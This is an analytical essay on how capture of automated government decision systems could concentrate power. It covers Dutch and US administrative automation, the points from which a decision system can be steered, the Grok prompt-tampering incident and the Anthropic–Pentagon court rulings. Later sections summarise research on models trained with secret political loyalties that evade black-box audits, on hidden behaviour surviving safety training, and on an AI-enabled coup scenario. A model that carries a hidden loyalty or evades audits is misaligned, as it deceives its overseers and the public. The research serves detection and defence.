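# How Control of Automated Government Decision Systems Could Concentrate Power

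## What automated administration is and what capturing it would mean

Automated administration is government work in which software makes, ranks, drafts or recommends decisions that officials used to make. It long predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Computers in the Netherlands were deciding student grant applications in the 1980s. Agencies now also use AI to screen grant applications, summarise long reports and write first drafts of official documents. A decision system is everything that produces such a decision, including the program or model, its data, the instructions its operators give it, the screens on which staff read the output, and the staff themselves. Many of these systems contain a threshold, a score that determines whether a case passes, fails or goes to a person for review.

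Whoever controlled a government's automated decision systems might change who receives public money, or which policies the state carries out, without any change to elections, statutes or offices. How much they could change depends on how much discretion the law leaves in turning what a parliament enacts into what a citizen gets. An ordinary benefit programme shows where that discretion lies.

### From statute to payment

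*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student-grant scheme from the days of paper files to the end of the 1990s. For decades, officials had to judge whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and the education ministry treated the award as a favour it could grant or refuse. The Student Finance Act of 1986 instead set out the assessment in elaborate detail. This reduced officials' discretion, the room for choice that a law leaves to those who carry it out. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) quotes a 1969 definition of discretion as an official's freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". Inaction belongs in the definition because an official who leaves a file untouched has also made a decision.

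Even a detailed statute needs more specific rules to settle questions such as when parents count as unwilling to pay for their child's studies, or how to calculate a student's travel costs. When a computer does the assessing, its designers settle these questions in code, and they can get the law wrong. They apparently did so with travel costs, since the administrative court rejected the reading of the Act they had built into the system.

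Next, a parliament votes a budget, and a ministry releases the money to the agency that will spend it. How much discretion this step allows depends on what the statute promises. If everyone who passes the test has a right to a grant, the ministry must fund them all, and its discretion is limited to estimates and timing. If the grant is discretionary, the size of the budget determines how many applicants succeed, so whoever sets or forecasts it is making policy.

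Discretion used to be most visible in individual decisions. Dutch student grants officers estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could also pay for an education. After 1986, none of this could happen in routine cases because no officer assessed the student.

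Even payments that look mechanical depend on choices about data. By the end of the 1990s, the student-finance agency was connecting its computers to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities, so that it could use tax records to calculate grants. Such a link works properly only if both bodies define "income" the same way. Bovens and Zouridis point out that aligning the two definitions has political consequences, even though it looks like routine administration.

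### From the counter to the code

In 1980, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have real discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that, in practice, they make public policy as much as legislatures do. Bovens and Zouridis describe how the introduction of computers affected these employees.

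In the grants office the change took about thirty years. The first machines, in the mid-1960s, stored records and printed letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it. Letter templates required categories, categories required a standard test, and the test fixed what information the office collected. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, and the officer, who formally still assessed the application, in practice pressed a button to accept or reject it. After the 1986 Act, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer made and printed the decision, with no official involved unless the student lodged an objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. When students began to submit their data electronically in the 1990s, the clerks started to disappear as well. That left a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design,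 link and maintain the software and hardly ever handle a case.

Dutch speeding fines went through most of the same change in a single reform. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Since then, cameras have photographed number plates and a central agency's computers have sent out the fines. Drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of a smaller fine, but the new law removed that chance.

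Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in automation. It put an end to the official who looked out of the window at the student's car, and they cite research that found better legal quality in decisions that expert systems fully support. They worry that discretion has moved to the people who turn loose legal standards into fixed tests that software can apply, a process usually called codification. These people choose the definitions, resolve the vague terms and decide which databases to join. Their choices affect every applicant, while a grants officer's prejudice affected only the applicants that officer handled. Politicians had approved the regulations and the spending on computers, but the country never openly debated whether it wanted this kind of administration.

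Bovens and Zouridis draw their evidence from two high-volume, rule-bound programmes in one country, and they limit their claim to agencies of that kind. Statutes in "if this, then that" form convert easily into code, unlike those that require an official to weigh interests. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether the same change would ever reach teaching, nursing or policing. In *The Automated State* (2024), the lawyer David Freeman Engstrom says that bigger data and better analytics have since brought automation to work that calls for discretion, including consequential tasks that nobody used to think software could handle, such as choosing whom to investigate.

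Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution rather than simply removing it from the front line. They say it takes discretion out of routine work and sometimes expands it in hard cases. One of their examples is SALER, a warning system that the regional government of Valencia, in Spain, uses to spot irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treat its alerts as leads and remain free to dismiss them. The paper is conceptual and uses its cases as illustrations, so it shows that software can leave officials with real choices, but not how often it does. In both accounts, discretion survives automation, but they differ over who ends up with it.

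### What would count as capture

The idea that someone might exploit this shift took its present form in three works of 2025, each with a different culprit in mind.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they need them as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, and that human influence could erode as AI takes over this work, even if nobody is seeking power. Elections might continue but decide less and less.

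In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person or a small group could deliberately seize control of a state using AI workers openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the principal they are supposed to work for), or exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, far beyond what existed at the time.

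In an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein described five ways AI could concentrate authority in the American presidency, including direct presidential control of agency decisions (Rozenshtein, 2025). He said existing legal powers would allow this, and that today's tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough.

The capture of automated administration overlaps with all three. Capture here means that an actor has lasting control of a public body or its tools and uses that control for ends the law did not set. The word comes from the study of industries that came to steer their own regulators. The definition has to distinguish capture from four things that resemble it from outside.

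Honest error is different from capture. Engstrom describes an algorithm in Michigan that wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people for fraud and gave them only days to respond, another in Arkansas that cut off families' disability benefits, and a Dutch system that falsely accused about 20,000 families of cheating on child benefits. These systems did great harm, but nothing in Engstrom's account suggests that anyone had taken control of the software for their own ends. An error could become capture if someone with the power to correct it left it in place because the result suited them. So what officials did after learning of a fault is better evidence of whether capture occurred than the fault itself.

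Lawful political direction is harder to separate from capture. An office for children and families in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many people detest the policy, but Sanders and Schneier (2026), who are generally wary of such systems, argue in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that the dispute is with the policy itself, not with the idea that agencies should comply with executive orders. American law has also moved in the president's favour. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, a decision that Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*,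 regards as the end of a ninety-year arrangement. A president therefore does not capture an agency merely by steering it through software. The case would look different if the software applied criteria that no statute or order contained, or kept applying criteria after a court had struck them down.

A coup replaces the people who hold power or frees them from constitutional limits. Capture can leave every minister and judge in place, and it may involve only one agency. Control of enough agencies would help someone trying to take over the whole state, but most of what capture could achieve falls well short of that.

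Finally, an AI system might pursue aims of its own. Forethought treats that danger as separate from a coup by people. It is also separate from capture, which must benefit a person or an organisation of people. A system with a secret loyalty counts as capture because it serves someone. The slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe is not capture, though it could make capture easier by leaving fewer people who might object.

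### Four conditions

Capture of this kind would concentrate power only if four conditions held together: wide reliance on the system, control of it by a few people, weak checking, and lasting effects. All four together can't be more probable than the least probable one, so showing that one is far-fetched in a given agency is enough to dismiss the threat there. But the conditions are not independent. An agency that has let go of the staff who used to decide its cases relies more on the software and has also lost the people most likely to notice a problem.

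Wide reliance means that the system's output normally becomes the decision and that the agency could not easily do the work another way. Dutch speeding fines reached this point in the 1990s. Control is concentrated when a few people can change the treatment of every case at once, whether they work in a minister's office, an IT department or a supplier's headquarters.

Checks are weak where courts, auditors, appellants and staff would fail to spot misuse or fail to reverse it. Engstrom gives two reasons to expect this in some places: individual appeals correct individual errors but do little about a fault in the system, and American law deliberately keeps most decisions about whom to pursue away from judges. But checks sometimes apply to the code itself, as the ruling on Dutch travel costs shows.

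Effects are lasting if they continue after they are discovered or after the government changes. Examples include money that nobody can recover and expertise lost when staff were dismissed. The Dutch benefits scandal reportedly brought down a cabinet in 2021, one of the strongest political reactions a democracy can produce, but by then thousands of families had already faced false accusations.

### How much governments use it now

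The fullest count comes from the United States, where agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president. The inventory updated in April 2026 has 3,611 entries. An unofficial recount of the file, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, gives their stages:

| Stage | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In development or purchase | 1,479 | 41% |
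| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a higher figure of 1,818 uses "deployed or piloted". This is exactly 338 more than the recount, so it seems to count the entries without a stage as active.

Reports of growth need similar care. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says the number of reported uses rose by 105% in a year, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 69%, from a larger 2024 figure. In both counts, part of the rise comes from changes in reporting rather than greater use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 when it began listing research projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had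 not changed much. Excluding NASA, the government still added about a thousand entries.

Of the 3,611 entries, 445, or about 12%, are labeled "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them, while HHS, which has the longest list, has two. The label applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, a test that the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter called extremely narrow. An agency can therefore leave the label off a system that ranks cases for an official to sign, by reasoning that the official makes the decision, even if the official hardly ever departs from the ranking. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk status between the 2024 and 2025 lists, nine of them law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

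The inventory shows very little about how heavily agencies rely on AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in, from the vendor's name to the demographic variables in the model. None of the fields records how many decisions pass through a system, what share of a programme's cases that represents, or how often staff overrule it. A laboratory prototype and a tool that sorts a million claims each count as one entry. The description is typically a single sentence, according to Sanders and Schneier. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report at all, and Brookings notes that the lists leave out the AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team.

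Agency reports also obscure how widely everyday tools are used, because an agency can report drafting documents or summarising reports with AI once, no matter how many offices do it. In April 2026, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A chatbot that thousands of officials consult before writing memos could influence more decisions than most of the separately listed systems.

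The record on safeguards is also patchy. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. AI Analytics counts only 16 of the 445 with an established way to appeal and 317 with no answer to the question about appeals. The second figure overstates the problem, because OMB requires those answers only for fully deployed systems and many of the 445 are still in development. A blank answer also does not prove that an agency skipped the work. In an earlier review, GAO, the audit office of Congress, had told fifteen agencies to bring their inventories into line with the guidance.

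Other governments count automated systems differently or are at a different stage in using them. Canada opened a register of AI uses in 2025, and an earlier directive requires a risk score and an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. Such systems are a better unit to count than the American "use case", because they are defined by the decision. Since 2016, France has required agencies to tell people when an algorithm played a part in a decision about them. South Korea's science ministry has set up an in-house team, AI Sapiens, to build AI agents for officials and rely less on outside suppliers. The team's first working tool gathers news about AI. It also plans tools closer to decisions about spending and legislation, including automatic summary tables for budget requests and for the review of bills.

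Sceptics reply that governments adopt software slowly and badly, so wide reliance, which the other conditions depend on, remains remote. Much of the American evidence supports them. Nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known stage are pilots or have not started. Brookings describes agencies that avoid risk and must plan their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, by which time a pilot can be obsolete. About 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical job advertisements the government has posted since 2016 mentioned AI. Eleven small agencies reported a combined 60 AI uses.

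Two things weaken the objection. The first is that it describes the government as a whole, while reliance builds up programme by programme. The Dutch grants office took two decades to go from its first computer to decisions without officials, while the traffic authorities made the same change in one reform. Both ended up depending on their systems almost entirely, with technology that looks primitive now. The second is that the American lists describe 2025, and the number of entries had grown fivefold in two years.

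Adopting software badly does not protect an agency from capture. The Dutch student-finance agency kept relying on its computers even though they ran poorly for years, on incompatible systems, and drew complaints from students and staff. An agency that cannot run its software well tends to depend on whoever can. Among the American entries that record who built a system, contractors were involved in about 63% of all uses and 72% of those in full operation.

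## The points from which a decision system can be steered, and who holds them

When an agency depends on software, some of its discretion belongs to the people who can change that software, and they seldom all work in one office. In a hypothetical ministry that pays grants to small firms, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) compares each application with the scheme's rules and scores it from 0 to 100. Firms that score 70 or more get a grant, firms that score below 50 are refused, and an officer reviews the rest. At least eight parts of this arrangement affect who gets the money: the objective, the training data, the instructions, the documents the model retrieves, the thresholds, the updates, the access rights and the supply contract. They differ in how many people can change them and in what evidence a change leaves.

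### Objective and training data

The objective is the quantity or instruction that the system works to satisfy. The ministry's statute may provide for support to "viable" firms. No program can measure viability directly, so somebody picks a stand-in, such as survival after three years or jobs created per euro. Measuring survival would favour established firms in safe trades, while measuring jobs would favour restaurants over software companies. Ministers and senior officials usually set the broad goal, and designers choose the measure. A general model also has aims that its developer trained into it, such as avoiding harm, which operate alongside the ministry's own.

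A change to a decision system's goal is normally recorded in a regulation, a policy memo or a tender specification, but a change to the measure used for that goal may appear only as a line in a design document. Anyone who compares that line with the statute can spot a mismatch, but they can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the designer was dishonest.

Training data are the examples from which developers build a model. An older scoring program might be trained on the agency's past decisions, and if officers used to turn down applicants from one district, the program will tend to score applicants from that district low. A language model learns first from text that its developer gathers, then from further examples that teach it how to respond. Altering the examples can change how the model treats every later case, without any written rule that a critic could point to. The developer and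 the firms that supply or label the data control most of it, while an agency that trains the model further on its own files controls the last portion.

If somebody keeps the examples, an auditor can search them like any other files. The finished model is a much poorer record because it can consist of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can read a preference for one kind of applicant directly from them.

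### Instructions, retrieved documents and thresholds

Before each case, a deployed language model receives a standing instruction, usually called a system prompt, which its operator writes in ordinary language. Adding one sentence that tells the model to give extra weight to firms in certain regions could shift grants to those regions. The change takes effect at once and requires no programming. The agency, a contractor or the company that runs the model can make it, depending on who maintains the service. Software teams commonly keep a record of who changed a prompt and when, and often require a colleague's approval, but someone with enough access can sometimes bypass both.

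This reportedly happened in May 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked it for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement reproduced there, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

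xAI promised further checks and put its prompts on GitHub, a public site for code. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. It did not say who had made the May edit, a gap that Gizmodo pointed out, or what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

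This account comes from xAI, which had an interest in calling the change unauthorised. But even by that account, someone changed a widely used system's answers to the public by editing a few lines of text, despite a rule requiring review. xAI could date the edit closely, so it presumably had a log. Outsiders noticed because the edit was clumsy and produced remarks about South Africa in a conversation about baseball. An instruction that took a few points off certain firms' scores would be harder to notice, because it would affect only the intended cases and no applicant sees the other applicants' scores.

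Many systems also look up documents while they work on a case, including current guidance, earlier decisions and the applicant's file. Someone who replaced the ministry's guidance with an outdated version, or removed precedents in which the ministry had approved a certain kind of firm, could shift the recommendations without changing the model or its instructions. The people who can do this often have no technical role and instead maintain the guidance library, manage the records or decide which databases to connect. Applicants can also influence the system through the documents they submit, because a model can treat text in them as an instruction. The library may keep an edit history, but that is of little use unless the system also stores, with each case, the version the model retrieved.

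A threshold is the easiest part to understand and to move. Suppose 10,000 firms apply to the ministry and 600 of them score between 70 and 74. Raising the pass mark from 70 to 75 sends all 600 to an officer instead of approving them automatically, even though their scores haven't changed. If the officers have no time for 600 more files, those firms wait. A programme manager usually makes such changes, often for good reasons like a shrinking budget or a growing backlog, so someone who moves the threshold for a bad reason can cite one of these instead.

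The change is one number in a settings file, and the jump in referrals would show up in the monthly totals. Separate thresholds for different regions or types of firm are harder to see there, because extra approvals in one group can offset extra refusals in another.

### Updates, access rights and the supply contract

An update replaces the model with a newer version. Afterwards, a firm that used to score 72 might score 66, so the same thresholds can produce different decisions. The model's developer makes the new version and can install it if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but on a closed government network the agency or its contractor has to install it. An update normally leaves a version number and some release notes, which are unlikely to cover its effect on small-business grant decisions. The agency can find out what changed by running old cases through both versions,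 if it still has the old one.

Access rights determine who may edit the prompt, move the threshold, install the update or delete the log. Changing these rights does not directly alter any decisions, but it changes who is able to alter them. System administrators grant the rights on managers' instructions, and the software generally records each grant. That record is weak evidence if the administrator who grants the rights can also edit it, which is one argument for separating the two powers.

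The supply contract affects all the other parts. It can specify who owns the data and logs, who may inspect the model, which uses the supplier forbids, how much notice the agency gets of an update, and how the agency can end the contract. Procurement officials and the supplier negotiate it, sometimes under a minister's supervision. Because it is a signed document, it leaves the clearest record of the eight, but only for people allowed to read it.

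In 2026, a dispute over such terms reached two American federal courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The company refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded "all lawful use" without these exceptions, which Anthropic rejected. On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and the department gave itself 180 days to take Anthropic's products off its systems. The department relied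 on two statutes, and its use of each was challenged in a different court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she calls the government's record "slim". The whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, which the government later abandoned. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access, and found its technology no riskier than any other "black box" model. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising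 it, had denied it a hearing and had exceeded the statute. Days before making the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency production powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts. Lin thought this proposal hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and builds restrictions into the model. He writes that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*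 (2026) mentions that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a current overseas operation. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model stopped carrying out requests during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable.

The statute in this case covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation. It saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

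The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The statute Lin applied requires an "adversary" who would sabotage or subvert a system, and the appeals judges said they did not dispute her conclusions under it. The factual findings are also compatible, because a developer with no access to a delivered model has still shaped it through training and will shape the next version. On a closed network, a developer can steer the model only at those two points. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a government system.

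The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was concerned instead about the government's power over contractors. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not safety restrictions that an American company builds in openly. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review add that the same reading could apply to any supplier that can push out an update or cut off a customer who fails to pay.

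Henderson's point matters for capture because a supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles outside government to misuse of its model. The majority treated a developer's influence as a danger to the state, which it can be, but its ruling also gave the department strong leverage over developers who refuse. The ruling may not be final, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

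### Who can reach which part

Arrangements vary from agency to agency, but a system like the invented ministry's would typically divide control as follows.

| Actor | Can change directly | Can change through others |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Objective, choice of supplier | Instructions, thresholds, access rights |
| Agency technical staff | Instructions, retrieved documents, thresholds, access rights | Timing of updates |
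| Contractors | Whatever they run for the agency, often instructions and thresholds | Objective, through the design |
| Model developers | Training data, updates | Permitted uses, through the contract |
| Intruders | Whatever a stolen account opens | Retrieved documents, training data |
| The model | Its own output | Files and settings, if it has permission to edit them |

Political leaders usually steer decision systems indirectly, by issuing orders, appointing the people who run agencies and choosing suppliers. Much of this is lawful direction, like the American orders behind the screening of grants for diversity programmes. Leaders are constrained by statutes that fix the objective, by judges, and by the officials who must carry out an order and might object to it or leak it. Automation weakens the constraint that officials provide. A minister who wanted a thousand officers to favour certain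 firms would have to tell all of them, whereas a change to the prompt might involve three people. Forethought argues that even dictators have always needed other people to fight and administer for them, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end that need.

Agency technical staff have access to the parts of the system that can be changed fastest. Logs and review by colleagues constrain them, but both work better against a junior employee than against the person who runs the department. In Albania, for example, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and oversees Diella, a chatbot that the government launched in January 2025 and gave the title of minister later that year. AKSHI also manages the state's digital infrastructure. DW reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Rama has said that Diella will eventually help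 monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders.

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director general and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, allegations that remain unproven. Seizure orders cover more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. About a month after the operation, Koha reported that the director and deputy were under house arrest but that prosecutors had not formally charged them. A businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure was arrested on 26 August 2026, according to Tirana Times (2026).

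The tender-rigging accusations against AKSHI's leaders concern the agency's own contracts, and none of the reports suggests that anyone altered Diella's output. An IT expert told DW that there is no public evidence that the system makes decisions independently. So this is not a known case of a captured decision system. But AKSHI still administers Diella, even though the software is now called a minister. If Diella did come to score tenders, AKSHI would probably have the power to adjust the scoring. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because many of the agency's contracts and financial data have been confidential for years, according to ACQJ's *SPAK also at AKSHI*.

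Contractors can sometimes change more of a system than the agency's own staff can. A firm that designs a system, runs it and stores its logs can change almost any part of it, and also holds the evidence of any changes. Contract terms, acceptance tests and the fear of losing the business restrain the firm, but the agency needs people who understand the system to enforce the terms or interpret the tests. Contractors were involved in most of the US government's AI uses for which the builder is on record, so this risk is probably more common than any from the developers of the most advanced models.

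A model developer has less detailed control over any one programme but can affect many agencies at once. It may not know that the hypothetical ministry exists, let alone what its pass mark is. To favour particular people, it would have to give the model a general tendency to favour them whenever their interests came up. Testing by customers, objections from its own employees and the commercial cost of exposure all make this harder.

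Intruders have no authorized access, so they can do only what the account they break into allows. Passwords, network barriers and monitoring guard against break-ins, which tend to leave traces such as logins at odd hours, though a skilled intruder will try to erase them. An intruder's control is less secure than an insider's, since the agency can close the account and restore the old settings once it notices. Tampering with training data would be harder to undo, because restoring the settings would not remove what the model had already learned.

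The model belongs on the list because its output can differ from what everyone in charge of it intended. A model that only returns scores can return wrong ones, while an agent, which carries out tasks on its own, might also edit records or the guidance it later retrieves, if its account allows it. The user knows at once when a model openly refuses a task, as Claude did with the researchers, but a score that is slightly and consistently wrong draws no attention. Such an error amounts to capture only if it serves somebody, as it would if the model had a secret loyalty.

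### Secret loyalties

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty, ahead of government officials and foreign states. In the scenario it fears most, a chief executive has replaced the staff who build models with AI systems that obey only that executive. The executive has them make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors until the loyalty reaches government or military systems. Many copies can descend from a few compromised models, so one act could affect a whole workforce. This scenario depends on AI that can do the research itself, but simpler kinds of hidden behaviour need much less.

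Researchers have deliberately created such behaviour to test whether it can be detected. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small, openly available models to favour one politician. In ordinary use, the models behaved like normal assistants. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. In new test conversations of this kind, models of all three sizes did so about 70% of the time. They did so in at most about 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

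The two researchers then tested the models as an outsider would, using only questions and answers. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, none of the five kinds of questioning exposed the loyalty, and an automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the altered models from untouched ones. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of question type and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and many combinations still revealed nothing. Even auditors who knew both the politician and the circumstances had trouble interpreting the automated tool's results. The smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so an agency that relied on such a test could accuse an innocent supplier.

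Checking the training data worked better. A separate language model was asked to rate samples of the training conversations for anything worrying. It picked out planted conversations even when they made up a small share of the total, but it raised more false alarms as that share fell.

Lamerton and Roger summarise earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that some of that training may conceal the behaviour rather than remove it. Marks and colleagues had one team hide an objective in a model and other teams look for it. Methods that examined the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. In another experiment, a fairly simple test of a model's internal activity detected planted behaviour, but nobody yet knows whether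 it would work on a model trained to evade it.

These results show that people can create narrow hidden loyalties and that questioning a model from outside is a poor way to find them. They are weaker evidence about a system that ranks grants, because the models were small, the planted behaviour was blatant once it appeared, and the auditors had limited means, with no access to the model's internal workings. A slight tilt in thousands of scores might be harder to notice in any one case but easier to find statistically, because an agency can compare how similar applicants fared.

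No public evidence shows a secret loyalty in any deployed government system. That is only mildly reassuring, given how often the audits missed loyalties that the researchers knew were there. An agency that buys a finished commercial model can usually question it freely, as those outside auditors could, but the developer keeps the training data, where the planted examples were easiest to find.

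## What changes when officials only approve, or are replaced

An agency that cannot detect a hidden bias in its model still has a safeguard if an official must approve each decision, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". This works only if the official can recognise a bad recommendation, has time to look for one and is free to reject it. Officials can also hinder someone who wants to misuse a public body by refusing orders, stalling, talking to journalists or disagreeing about what a rule means, and the agency loses these checks too if it later removes the official.

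### What reaches the official's desk

Suppose an officer in the hypothetical small-business ministry opens an application that scored 58, within the range that needs review. The screen shows a summary of the firm's accounts, extracts from three documents and a draft letter of refusal. The officer has the authority to decide, but the software has already determined what information appears, when the file comes up and what the letter will say if the officer doesn't change it.

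The officer can't weigh a document that the summary leaves out, and a model's account of the evidence can depend on who is asking. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a test in which a model answered two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model described the evidence as favouring strong regulation in its reply to the first office and caution in its reply to the second, both with "medium" confidence. Each email also mentioned the sender's own worries, so the model had more information about the sender than a name. The tests were small, and similar changes often made no difference.

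*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured a related effect in six models working as agents with a stored memory about the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources in the answer shifted to the political right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant in only two of the six models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On its own, a tendency like this would mostly confirm what an official already believed, but someone who controlled the models' instructions could choose the direction of the shift.

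The order of the queue matters most when money or time runs out before everyone in it has been helped. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that language models' rankings of people seeking homeless services barely matched either the official scores or caseworkers' decisions. An agency could therefore change who gets help first by replacing one ranking with another, even if its caseworkers kept working down the list as before.

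Lists and suggestions can also change how much work real officials finish on time. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received case lists drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, which suggests that the managers' discretion had been useful. Adding suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases raised the share by about 4 points. The experiment tested when officials finished their cases, so it can't show whether they would approve a bad decision.

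A ready-made draft has even more influence, because it becomes the decision unless somebody objects. Whoever writes it chooses which facts count and the order of the reasons. The secretariats of imperial China did this when they attached proposed replies to the papers an emperor had to answer. AlgorithmWatch reports that Merz tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording".

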